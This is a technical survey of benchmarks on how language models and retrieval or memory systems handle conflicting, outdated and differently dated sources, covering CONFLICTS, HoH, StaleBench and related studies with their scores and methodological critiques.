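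Later checks support the lower figure. Khatri and colleagues built a similar judge, also using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders on 92% of 100 responses. But about 90% of those responses were good, so kappa was only 0.46. Kappa between two human graders was 0.67. Mishra and colleagues compared a panel of three open-model judges with human graders on 350 responses. Kappa was 0.41 for behaviour, 0.78 for grounding and 0.79 for whether the response adopted the correct answer. Kappa between their human graders was also only 0.67 on behaviour. Behaviour, the score that makes CONFLICTS distinctive, is thus the hardest for both model judges and people to grade consistently.

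The judge's instructions can also greatly change the results. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the questions again with the original vanilla prompt, but had to write their own judge prompt based on the published definitions and examples.

| Prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Original study, 458 questions | Khatri and colleagues, 406 questions | Khatri and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge |
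|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 65.7 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| Pipeline | 75.1 | 91.6 | 89.7 |
| Oracle | 88.0 | 95.3 | 96.8 |

The vanilla score rose by 22 points, although nominally the same model wrote and graded the answers. Khatri and colleagues think their judge is more lenient, though updates to the hosted model may also have contributed. On disputed questions, the vanilla prompt scored 82.4%, compared with 36.2% originally. The original figure came from the same model with thinking switched on, so the two are not exactly comparable, but the gap is large enough that it is risky to treat 36.2% as the true share of balanced answers.

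The benefit of the pipeline is also uncertain. It scored 3.7 points above the vanilla prompt with the first judge and slightly below it with the second. Giving the model the correct category raised its score by 7.4 points with the first judge and 5.7 with the second, far less than the 22 points this model gained in the original study. In a different set-up, Mishra and colleagues gave the correct category to small models that they had already trained to identify it. The share of responses with the expected behaviour rose by only 1.3 points on average.

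None of this shows how well the leading models of late 2026 handle conflicts in their answers. Khatri and colleagues tested newer models only on naming the category, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the answers.

### Whether each category has one right response

In its project summary, Google Research describes the aim of *(D)RAGged Into a Conflict* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) as bringing responses closer to human preferences. The researchers based the expected behaviours on earlier studies and on how they thought a person would typically respond, but they report no survey of what users want. Most of the rules are still easy to defend, since few people would want an old count presented as an alternative to the new one. Whether each disagreement fits just one category is a harder question.

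Complementary information is especially hard to distinguish from conflicting opinions. According to the classification prompt, whether public transport is faster than driving is a complementary question, because the answer depends on the city and the time of day. Whether online learning is as effective as classroom teaching is classed as conflicting opinions, although the answer could equally depend on the subject and the student. The label determines whether the judge rewards or penalises an answer that presents a debate.

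Misinformation can be just as hard to distinguish from opinion. In the prompt's example of misinformation, one source "correctly" gives Israel's capital as Jerusalem and another "incorrectly" gives it as Tel Aviv. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem and regards the city as the capital, but most countries do not recognise it as such. A model would have good reason to treat the question as a dispute, but under the misinformation rule it should dismiss one of the sources.

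The rule for disputed questions also requires the model to be neutral, but not to weigh the evidence. That suits a question such as whether humans are fundamentally good. For a medical question, a reader may need to know that one side relies on large trials and the other on a few small ones. A summary that gave both sides equal space would satisfy the rule but could still mislead readers.

The scheme leaves out some reasonable responses. Cattan and colleagues decided against clarifying questions, so a model has to cover several meanings of "CI" and cannot ask which one the person meant. They also removed the 18 questions without relevant sources, which excluded cases where the best response is to decline. Mishra and colleagues added such cases to their test and counted a refusal as correct when the documents could not support an answer. With a 40-word prompt and before extra training, three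 of the four models they tested refused almost none of those 128 questions, and the fourth refused none. Other benchmarks have since used material from CONFLICTS, and *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* takes some of its questions about changing facts from there.

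## HoH: outdated and current passages side by side

Only 62 of the 458 questions in CONFLICTS are about outdated information. *HoH*, short for "How Outdated information Harms Retrieval-Augmented Generation" (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), covers only that cause of disagreement. Its benchmark has 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. As in CONFLICTS, a model should give the current answer and doesn't have to mention the old one, so HoH measures whether models pick the right passage, not whether they report a conflict.

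### From Wikipedia edits to questions

The questions come from facts that changed on Wikipedia during 2024. Ouyang and colleagues took copies of the encyclopedia from the first day of each month from June to November and compared each copy with the next. A program split both versions of every article into sentences and ran a diff algorithm, which programmers use to compare versions of their code. This produced 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences.

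Most edits don't change a fact, so simple rules first removed pairs in which an editor had only corrected a spelling, replaced a pronoun with a name, swapped one common phrase for another, or added or deleted text. About 943,000 pairs remained. A small language model then classified each remaining edit by whether it changed a fact. Three people labelled about 2,000 pairs to train and test the model, which received each pair as a single text with deletions struck through and additions underlined. It classified 96.8% of the test pairs correctly, and it marked about 134,000 of the 943,000 as factual changes.

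Finally, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a question that the two sentences answered differently, and a short answer from each. The researchers used further prompts to check the results and discarded any question that still failed after three rewrites. That left 96,124 questions, plus 5,129 new answers to existing questions whose facts had changed again.

One question is "Who is the current Master of the Horse?", a ceremonial post in the British royal household. The answer was Lord de Mauley in the June copy of the article and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July copy. The dataset stores each answer with its supporting sentence and the date of the copy.

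When people checked 500 of the questions, at least 98% met each quality criterion. But a few of the published examples are odd. One, based on a note in an article about Jamaica's football team, asks which opponent the team had just played when the player statistics were last correct. Another asks how the median income in Otago, New Zealand, compared with the national figure but doesn't give a year, so both answers could be right for their own time. Comparing copies also doesn't show why an editor changed a sentence, so some of the "outdated" answers may have been wrong from the start.

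### A score that subtracts wrong answers

Ouyang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 of the questions, and GPT-4o on 1,000. An LLM judge, again Llama 3.1 70B, sorted the answers into three groups. A "perfect" answer matches the current reference answer, a "missing" one says that the model is unsure, and every other answer is "harmful". These count as 1, 0 and −1, so the score for a set of questions is:

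score = percentage of perfect answers − percentage of harmful answers

For example, when Llama 70B received one current and one outdated passage, 83.00% of its answers were perfect, 6.95% were missing and 10.05% were harmful. Its score was 83.00 − 10.05 = 72.95. If it had said "Unsure" every time it was wrong, it would have scored 83.00.

"Harmful" is a strong word for this group, which includes every wrong answer, including those on minor topics such as football statistics. The judge seems reliable, since its precision and recall were at least 98.5% for all three groups in a manual check. Its task was much easier than judging behaviour in CONFLICTS because it only had to compare a short answer with a reference.

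A negative score in HoH means that a model gave more harmful answers than perfect ones. Qwen 7B scored −2.77, with 40.69% harmful answers and 37.92% perfect ones. HoH describes this result as "worse than random guessing", but choosing randomly between the two supplied answers would average zero, so Qwen did about as well as chance. A score of zero doesn't necessarily indicate guessing, because a model that always said "Unsure" would also score exactly zero.

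### Outdated passages and irrelevant ones

The prompt stated that the date was 1 November 2024 and showed when each document was last modified. It told the model to use the most recent relevant information and give an answer that was up to date as of that day. To answer correctly, a model only had to find the two passages that answered the question and use the one with the later date.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much an outdated passage hurts performance by comparing it with passages on a similar subject that did not contain the answer. The table gives scores for prompts with seven passages, sorted by relevance, one of which was always current.

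| Model | Current passage and six irrelevant ones | Current passage, one outdated and five irrelevant ones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0 | 63.9 | −24.1 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 63.6 | −24.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.9 | 49.2 | −31.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2 | 33.4 | −36.8 |

Irrelevant passages lowered scores only slightly. Llama 70B scored 89.1 with one irrelevant passage and 88.0 with six. Replacing one of the six with an outdated passage lowered its score by another 24 points. The number of passages stayed the same, so the drop came from the competing answer rather than from extra text. The models made similar mistakes when they could answer at length, so asking for short answers was not the main cause.

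*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (October 2026), an experiment on the stored notes of AI agents, found the same pattern. Both Qwen models it tested became less accurate when an obsolete statement replaced an unrelated one, with length held equal, and every newly wrong answer was the obsolete value. But the invented updates often contradicted well-known facts, so the models' memory may have favoured the old values.

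In HoH, an outdated passage did even more harm when the current one was absent. With no documents at all, Llama 70B answered 29% of the questions wrongly and said it was unsure about 62%. When given an outdated passage and an irrelevant one, it was wrong on 83% and unsure about only 5%. The researchers call this overconfidence, which is rather harsh, because most pages from a few months ago are still right and nothing in the prompt showed that this fact had changed. The errors models made when given both versions are better evidence of a weakness.

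### Newest first or newest last

The order of the passages mattered a great deal, which suggests that the models did not compare the dates. The table gives scores for prompts that contained only two passages, the current one and the outdated one.

| Model | Most relevant first | Newest first | Newest last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0 | 83.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9 | 55.6 | 44.6 |
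| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.9 | 7.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.5 | 58.0 | 71.4 |

Llama 70B scored 23 points higher when the newest passage came first, while Qwen 7B scored 54 points higher when it came last. GPT-4o also did better with the newest passage last, though adding five irrelevant passages almost removed the difference. Qwen scored −2.77 when the newest passage came first and the prompt included five irrelevant passages.

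Sorting by relevance gave each model a score close to the average of its scores under the other two orderings. This is probably because the passages were two versions of the same text, so the relevance ranking put the newer one first about half the time.

A developer could test which passage order works best for a model and sort the passages that way. That would bring Llama 70B within about five points of its score with a single irrelevant passage. But the same order would greatly lower Qwen 7B's score, so the developer would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

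### Pushing old pages down in search

Another approach is to keep outdated pages away from the generator. Ouyang and colleagues built a search engine over 219,463 documents, including current and earlier versions of the same articles. They compared an ordinary keyword ranking with one that penalized older pages.

| Share of questions with at least one such page in the top five | Ordinary ranking | Old pages ranked lower |
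|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Current page | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The age penalty removed the outdated page from the top five for 39 of every 100 questions, but it also removed the current page for 17. The penalty applies to every old page, including those that are still right, so an article last changed in July may be accurate in November yet rank below newer pages that don't answer the question. Looking further down the results did not solve the problem. With the penalty, the top 50 included a current page for only 83% of questions, compared with 96% under the ordinary ranking.

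Judging by HoH's scores, this trade seems to hurt Llama 70B more than it helps. Removing an outdated passage that sits beside a current one raises the model's score on a question by about 24 points. Losing the current passage lowers it by at least 83, because the model scores 64 with both passages and −19 with no documents. With the changes in the table, the average gain would be about 9 points and the average loss at least 14. This is a rough estimate, partly because the search engine returns whole documents and the generator reads short passages. Outdated passages hurt Qwen 7B more, so the trade could help or hurt that model.

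Two existing methods that use dates to choose passages had the same problem more severely. MRAG lowered the share of questions with an outdated passage in the top five from 0.55 to 0.06, but it also lowered the share with a current passage from 0.73 to 0.32. TempRALM lowered these shares to 0.24 and 0.47, respectively.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested a ranking that combined relevance with recency on sets of one current and two outdated documents. They measured how often retrieval made a model abandon a correct answer it had given without documents. When the dates were accurate, the ranking lowered that rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

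### Whether models recognise the current answer

Ouyang and colleagues also tested what they call timeliness awareness. They showed each model a question, both passages and a proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was the most relevant and current. The model should say yes to the current answer and no to the outdated one. They then compared these judgements with the answers the model had given to the same questions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of perfect answers, then the percentage of harmful ones.

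| The model's judgement | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both answers | 93.2 / 4.2 | 83.9 / 7.5 | 76.8 / 6.4 |
| Called both answers current | 76.5 / 23.3 | 68.8 / 23.6 | 61.3 / 22.3 |
| Called neither answer current | 52.4 / 35.9 | 52.6 / 24.3 | 44.3 / 21.8 |
| Confused the two | 24.7 / 72.7 | 33.8 / 50.4 | 26.7 / 49.4 |

When Llama 70B correctly judged which answer was current and which was outdated, it almost always gave the current one. When it confused the two, it gave a wrong answer 73% of the time, as one would expect if it consistently preferred the same passage. Most of its errors therefore seem to come from misjudging which passage is current rather than from failing to act on a correct judgement. The table doesn't prove that better judgement would improve the answers, because some questions may have been harder in both tests.

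The researchers interpret the third row differently. They count a model that calls neither answer current as having recognised the outdated one, and are puzzled that Llama 70B still gives so many wrong answers. But a model that rejects both answers has not distinguished between them. The two smaller models also gave about as many harmful answers in this row as when they called both answers current.

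### Old and new passages with newer models

All four models date from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models still lose accuracy when given outdated passages, but apparently less. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly with only the right evidence and 64.6% with outdated passages added. The questions and scoring differ from HoH's, so the drops are not directly comparable. Deliberately misleading passages reduced accuracy much further, to between 34% and 43%.

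*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses a reform that changed thousands of facts on one day. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all its districts and replaced its 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321, so many addresses now belong to a different province. The researchers asked models about these changes and gave them old and new passages together, in the same format.

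Seven small models that did not know about the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time. With only the new passage, they did so 2% to 19% of the time. Adding the date of each passage reduced outdated answers by at most 4 percentage points. Five models that did know about the reform, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. This is far better than HoH's result, but it doesn't show that newer models compare dates. These five models may have recognised the new province from memory, and they differed from the small models in size or developer.

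HoH's paired passages are nearly identical, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, whereas real outdated pages come from many sources and look different. The similarity probably makes HoH's passages easier to confuse, but their matching format probably helps models, since mixing formats in ViAdminShift led to more outdated answers. When the new information was in a Wikipedia excerpt and the old information was in a short passage generated from official tables, the small models gave outdated answers to 32% to 62% of questions, and the five better-informed models did so for 1% to 16%. The short passage stated the old fact more plainly, which may have mattered more than its date.

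Where today's date appears in the prompt can also affect the answer. Phan and Nguyen asked models about old addresses without supplying any passages. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt (the developer's general instructions at the start of a conversation), 10 of 12 models that knew about the reform still gave only the old province in at least 68% of answers. Putting "as of" and the date in the question worked better, and with reasoning on, it eliminated these answers for seven of eight models.

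*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in four small open models. When a model had learned the current holder of a post but answered with the previous one, adding a date to the question recovered the current name 61% to 81% of the time. HoH put today's date in the system prompt, so placing it elsewhere might have raised its scores. But this experiment and the previous one tested memory, and the effect may be smaller when the prompt contains dated passages.

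### Changing only the collection date

A document's revision date is when someone last changed its text, and its collection date is when a search system fetched a copy. Fetching an old page today does not make its contents newer. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models account for this difference.

Each model received two revisions of a Wikipedia page and a question about a date after the newer revision. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. A revision from August 2024 listed the Columbus Blue Jackets, and one from July 2025 listed the Boston Bruins. The prompt included both revision dates and a note that the collection date was only when someone had fetched the page.

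The researchers then gave one revision a collection date of 16 July 2025, the same as the date in the question, and the other a date of 17 July. In a second prompt, they swapped the dates and changed nothing else. The correct answer was the Bruins for both prompts.

On 595 pages, five open models gave the newer answer 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less often when the older revision had the matching collection date. Qwen 2.5 72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. The share of answers that matched the older revision rose by similar amounts, so the models were mostly switching from the newer answer to the older one.

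Oh and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations:

- Telling the models not to choose by collection date made little difference. On a separate set of 128 pages, accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points.
- The effect did not depend on matching strings of text. It remained when the question gave its date in words, such as "January 16, 2025", and the documents used numbers.
- The models were not just choosing the page that someone had collected first. They also lost 29.0 to 39.6 points when the other collection date was the day before the date in the question, instead of the day after.
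- Memory was not necessary. With invented people and organisations, accuracy fell by more than 90 points in all five models.

The swap had little effect when both collection dates were months away from the date in the question. The models seem to look for a date close to the one in the question and trust the text beside it, even when the prompt explains that the date means something else. If they had reasoned about the dates, they would have used the revision dates, which were identical in both prompts.

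Reasoning before answering helped some models, but not all. It reduced the loss for Qwen 3.5 35B from 30.1 points to 11.1, but another reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Nano, lost 51.8 points. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two of the strongest models of late 2026, lost at most 2.3 points from the swap on the 128 Wikipedia pages, whether they used high or low reasoning effort. Without documents, they answered at most 22% of these questions correctly, so memory cannot explain most of their success.

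Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14.1 points on the invented records at low effort, mainly because it gave longer answers that didn't exactly match the reference. Nearly all of them still included the newer answer. The results for these two models are what one would expect if they understood the different dates. But the results don't show how the models reached their answers, and neither model could run with its reasoning completely off for comparison.

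The researchers chose the collection dates to test for an effect, so the losses do not estimate how often real search systems go wrong. For a developer using an older or smaller model, the practical risk is that a search tool adds the date it downloaded each page to the prompt. An old page fetched today would then carry today's date.

### Recency and stated reliability

A newer source is not always better, so a model may have to weigh a source's date against other evidence. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models use recency and stated reliability, testing seven open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on invented data.

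Each prompt described a risk that varied between 0 and 1 over several minutes, using a list of measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite conclusions. The model had to predict whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. In one example, a patient's measurements from 14:02 to 14:09 were high, but a summary covering 14:26 to 14:33 described a low risk. The question was about 14:34, so the more recent summary was the better guide.

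In the reliability test, the two sources covered the same minutes, and one was marked as unreliable. Either the measurements were half missing, or a note said that the summary came from partly corrupted data. Most models lost more accuracy here than in the recency test. They followed the newer source more consistently than the reliable one, whether the newer source was text or numbers.

This does not show that the models reasoned about time. The newer source was right in every recency question, so a model that always chose the source with the latest timestamp would have answered nearly all of them correctly. A better test would include cases where the newer source was unreliable, but Carletti and colleagues varied recency and reliability separately.

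The reliability test was also less clear-cut. In one example, the surviving measurements were 0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16, while the summary described a high risk. The researchers count the summary as correct because the list of measurements has gaps. A careful reader might still trust four consistent measurements over a vague description, so some of the models' apparent mistakes were reasonable. Recency may have seemed the stronger cue partly because it pointed more clearly to one answer.

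Nearly all the models also gave more weight to evidence near the end of the prompt, as Qwen 7B and GPT-4o did in HoH, though the two Llama models there did not. Even where the timestamps clearly favoured one source, most models generally did better when that source came last. These small models use dates, but the order of the evidence can still change their answers.

### When a document stops applying

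Ahmed and colleagues instead tested dates by keeping one old document fixed and changing only the date of the question. They used 50 cases in which an official source showed when earlier advice or rules had stopped applying. The model had to choose between the old answer and the current one, first for a date when the document was still valid and then for a date after it had been replaced.

When the prompt gave only dates, the models changed their answers only slightly more often than if they had ignored the dates. When the prompt also stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller versions of both models improved less.

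The larger models could therefore compare two dates once they knew which ones mattered. They failed with dates alone partly because of the test's design, since a publication date shows when a document was written, not when its advice went out of date. Nothing else in the prompt showed that a replacement existed, so a model could have known about it only from memory. HoH's prompts did contain the replacement, so the errors there are harder to excuse. When a system retrieves only the old document, it needs its own record of which version replaced which.

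## StaleBench: replaced versions in agent memory and document stores

An AI assistant's memory, like a document collection, can keep replaced versions of a fact. The assistant saves short notes from its conversations and searches them later, so if a user moves house twice, the memory may hold three home addresses.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) gives the example of the cyclist Peter Sagan. A memory contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Someone asks which team he plays for now. The question names Sagan but neither team, so both sentences match it about equally well.

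Better matching of meaning would not solve this. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared stored facts with sentences that either restated or contradicted them. Average similarity to the original was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for restatements. An update may change a single number, while a restatement may change most of the words, so a system can't use similarity to tell them apart.

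### What StaleBench measures

StaleBench contains 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as athletes' teams and companies' owners. The dates come from Wikidata, a public database, so the systems under test don't affect which answer counts as current. Murshed used 424 of the facts to choose settings and 468 for the main test. Each version of a fact is a one-sentence statement, with its year stored separately. A system receives the statements in chronological order and must then find the current value.

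The main ranking measure, current@1, is the share of questions for which the first search result gives the current value of the right fact. A second measure, contamination@5, is the share for which the first five results include both a current and an outdated version. If a search returns Sagan's current team first and his old team second, it passes current@1 but counts as contaminated. Low contamination doesn't show that the results are current, because a search that returns only outdated versions doesn't count as contaminated.

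Plain similarity search put the current version first for 46% of the questions and an outdated one first for 53%.

### How the memory systems did

Murshed also tested three available memory systems and a reimplementation of a fourth, ERASE, on 150 of the facts. They handle updates differently:

- Mem0, in its older release, asks a language model whether a new statement should add to, update or delete existing memories.
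- Graphiti keeps a contradicted statement but marks it as invalid.
- LangMem has a model rewrite similar memories and add new ones.
- ERASE has a model keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts closest to each new statement.

Qwen 2.5 14B then answered each question from the system's first five results. The table gives percentages. "By label" uses the record of which statement last wrote each memory, and "by text" uses the memory's text.

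| System | Current version first, by label | Current version first, by text | Contaminated top five, by text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46 | 46 | 97 | 57 |
| Mem0, older release (0.1.118) | 91 | 57 | 59 | 72 |
| Mem0, newer release (2.0.11) | 18 | 48 | 95 | 63 |
| Graphiti, default search | 35 | 35 | 95 | 59 |
| Graphiti, valid statements first | 83 | 83 | 12 | 89 |
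| LangMem with Qwen 2.5 14B | 77 | 77 | 17 | 83 |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | 80 | 15 | 75 | 61 |
| ERASE with Qwen 2.5 14B | 85 | 86 | 10 | 87 |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95 | 95 | 6 | 98 |

The older Mem0 release looks much better when judged by its memories' labels than by their text, because it sometimes updated a memory's label without rewriting the memory. The newer release no longer checks for updates when it adds a statement, and it turned 329 statements into 857 memories.

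Graphiti detected most of the changes and marked outdated statements as invalid, but its default search ignored those marks. Putting the valid statements first raised accuracy from 59% to 89%. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports the same fault. Given a withdrawn policy and its replacement, Graphiti returned both and ranked the withdrawn one higher.

With GLM-4.6, LangMem often combined a person's successive teams into one long career summary. Some summaries included jobs after 2020 that the model had learned in training, so a few of the answers marked wrong may have been true at a later date. ERASE did best, but its smaller model deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention. For 13% of the facts, no version was left in the search results.

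The results cover particular releases and only 150 facts, and one model wrote the answers, so they are better evidence of how such systems fail than of which one to choose.

### A better ranking and worse answers

Murshed then tried to improve the older Mem0 release's results without changing its stored memories. The first step identified the person or organisation in the question and moved all the memories about them to the top. Across 150 questions, Current@1, the share with the current version ranked first, rose from 0.913 to 0.973, but the share of correct answers fell from 0.720 to 0.573. The first five results now contained more versions of the same fact, and the generator often picked an old one.

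A second step kept only the newest memory about each person or organisation. Accuracy rose to 0.900, but Current@1, the ranking measure, stayed at 0.973 because it depends only on the first result, while the generator reads all five.

The 0.973 figure relies on Mem0's labels, so mislabeled memories could explain some of the gap between ranking and accuracy. Plain similarity search avoids this problem because it returns the original sentences. With the first step, its current@1 was 1.000 but its accuracy was 0.293. With both steps, its accuracy was also 1.000.

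The main test, on 468 questions, shows the same pattern with two answering models. The last two rows of the table are the most informative because the methods in those rows returned the same first result for every question and differed only in the other four results.

| Search method | Current version first | Contaminated top five | Qwen 2.5 14B, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Qwen 2.5 14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
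|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Newer of the top two results moved first | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Match the name, keep every version | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Match the name, keep one version | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

Without dates, keeping every version lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 percentage points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5 points. Showing the year of each statement almost eliminated the difference. A person who saw two undated sentences about Sagan's team couldn't tell which was current either, so much of this failure comes from leaving out the dates rather than from poor reasoning. But a developer can't always add dates, since neither Mem0 release returned the date when a fact became true.

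Qwen also tended to use whichever version came last. When Murshed gave it one current and one outdated statement without dates, it answered correctly 31% of the time with the current one first and 85% with the current one last. Search systems often list the best match first, which was the worse order for Qwen. GLM-4.6 scored 59% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Information about order doesn't always help small models. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* numbered each statement and explained in the prompt that higher numbers replaced lower ones. Replacing an unrelated statement with the old version still cut Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 100% to 45%, and that of the larger Qwen3 14B from 100% to 88%. On a set of 100 questions, retrieving about 34 statements instead of about four lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 45% to 32%, although the newest version was always among them. The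 updates were invented (one makes Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), which may explain why these models did worse than the ones that saw years in StaleBench.

Murshed argues that benchmarks should report contamination alongside current@1. In 42 comparisons between search methods, ranking by current@1 put the method with less accurate answers first 13 times, and ranking by contamination@5 did so twice. However, some of those comparisons involve Murshed's control, which keeps every version, or methods with almost equal accuracy. In the remaining 24, current@1 gives the wrong order three times and contamination@5 never does, which is too few errors to show that contamination is generally the better measure. Testing the generator's answers directly is safer than relying on either measure.

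### Keeping one version without a model

Murshed's fix needs no language model. It compares each statement and question with a list of known names by counting shared three-letter sequences. A new statement about a name already in the memory replaces the old statement. The same matching finds the right memory when someone asks a question. For Mem0, Murshed applied the matching only to the search results and left the stored memories unchanged.

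Murshed designed both the fix and the benchmark, so the benchmark may favour the fix. The 150 facts in the Mem0 test concern 150 different people and organisations, so keeping only one memory for each loses nothing. A real assistant may know several facts about one user, such as their employer, address and doctor, and would also have to work out which of these a new statement replaces.

The statements also arrived in the order the facts became true, so the newest was always right. In another test, the old version of a quarter of the facts arrived after the new one. The share of questions with the current version ranked first fell from 98.9% to 74.0%, but contamination stayed at zero. In the new failures, the generator would have received a single outdated statement with nothing to suggest a problem.

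Different forms of a name are another difficulty. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, the fix put the current version first for 83% of questions, compared with 17% for a simpler method that needed the exact full name. The fix still can't connect a nickname such as "VR46" to the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi unless someone adds the nickname to its list.

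Yadav, who develops the memory system MemStrata, tested a similar rule in it. MemStrata splits a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8080". A new value for the same subject and relation closes the old record. On four small sets of 20 to 30 changes each, MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly, compared with 20% to 47% for ordinary retrieval. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval. However, the old and new sentences differed only in the value and had no dates, so the ordinary system had almost no way to choose correctly. They also followed templates that are easy to split into three parts, unlike most real documents.

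### The newest text and the official one

In *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu (2026) built a synthetic set of company policies on 60 topics, such as parental leave and spending limits. Each topic has four official versions from different dates. For some topics, Xu added a recent Slack message with a wrong value, such as a colleague's rumour about a new limit. A system that always uses the newest text would answer with the wrong value.

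Each question asks for the current value, the value on a past date, or the current value for a topic with a rumour. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method ranked the right document first.

| Ranking method | Current value | Value on a past date | Current value despite a rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 50.0 | 1.7 | 61.9 |
| Similarity and time | 60.0 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
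| Similarity and confidence in the source | 58.3 | 5.0 | 66.7 |
| Xu's full system | 53.3 | 70.0 | 61.9 |

The full system, SmartVector, combines similarity, time, confidence and links between documents. It did no better than plain similarity on the rumour questions, even though its confidence score was meant to favour official sources. Xu says there are 18 of these questions and 138 in total, but the published percentages fit 21 and 141. Either way, the best and worst methods are only about two questions apart, so the benchmark is more useful for illustrating the problem than for choosing a solution.

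The confidence formula may be part of the reason. A policy document starts at 0.90 and a chat message at 0.30, but both scores halve every 30 days. Before any adjustment for use or feedback, a 48-day-old policy scores no higher than a message posted today, even though age doesn't make a policy less official. Removing the confidence score raised the full system's overall accuracy from 61.7% to 66.7%.

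A simple penalty for age, like the one tested on HoH's search engine, would have the same weakness. An alternative is to record each document's status. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) describe a document store that lets a model read only approved, current versions. They tested it on 30 questions about facts that differed between current and archived documents. Selecting documents by status and topic tags led to 29 correct answers, compared with 28 for keyword search over current and archived documents and 27 for keyword search over current documents alone.

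Those gaps are too small to show that status matters, and keyword search got one fewer answer right when the archived documents were removed. Sulpovar's company also develops ContextNest. Still, one of the errors shows the danger. When asked which error format the company's software interfaces use, the model confidently described the format from an archived standard. The judge caught the mistake because it was given the current facts and did not have to work out the document's status.

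### Validity intervals and questions about a past date

Status alone can't answer a question about the past, because the right source may be a policy that is no longer in force. For that, a system needs a validity interval for each version, which is the period when the version applied. A version is valid on date *t* if:

start ≤ *t* < end

The imaginary Orrin Museum limits what its staff may spend on a hotel room. Its document store holds three policies and a chat message.

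| Source | Limit per night | Valid from | Valid until | Date added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | €100 | 1 January 2024 | 1 March 2025 | 15 December 2023 |
| Second policy | €120 | 1 March 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 10 March 2025 |
| Third policy | €140 | 1 September 2026 | No end date | 5 August 2026 |
| Chat message | €200 | Unknown | Unknown | 1 December 2026 |

In December 2026, an employee asks about the limit for a trip on 15 June 2025. The answer is €120 because only the second policy covers that date. Choosing the newest text would give €200, and choosing the newest official text would give €140.

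The date a policy was added is not enough either. On 20 August 2026, the third policy was already in the store but would not apply for another 12 days, so the limit was still €120. The second policy arrived nine days after it took effect, so an employee who asked on 5 March 2025 would have been told €100, although the limit was already €120. An auditor may need to know both what the rule was and what the system could have known. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search, therefore calls for systems to keep the two dates separate and to recover the text in force on a given day, or report that there was none.

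In Xu's test, similarity search alone found the right version for only one of the 60 questions about past dates. Adding a time score, which drops almost to zero when the date in the question falls outside a document's validity interval, raised that to 43. Choosing at random among a topic's four versions would get about 15 right, so a quirk of the synthetic text may have made similarity search look worse than it would elsewhere. The benchmark also supplied the validity intervals, which real documents often leave out.

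*NuggetIndex* (2026) describes a way to infer a fact's interval. The interval starts at a date given in the text or, if there is none, at the document's own date. It stays open until the text gives an end date, an edit removes the fact, or a newer conflicting value appears with at least two pieces of evidence. Under the last condition, the museum's single chat message would not be enough to end the third policy's interval. But two colleagues repeating the same rumour might end it, and a real change that appeared in only one document might not.

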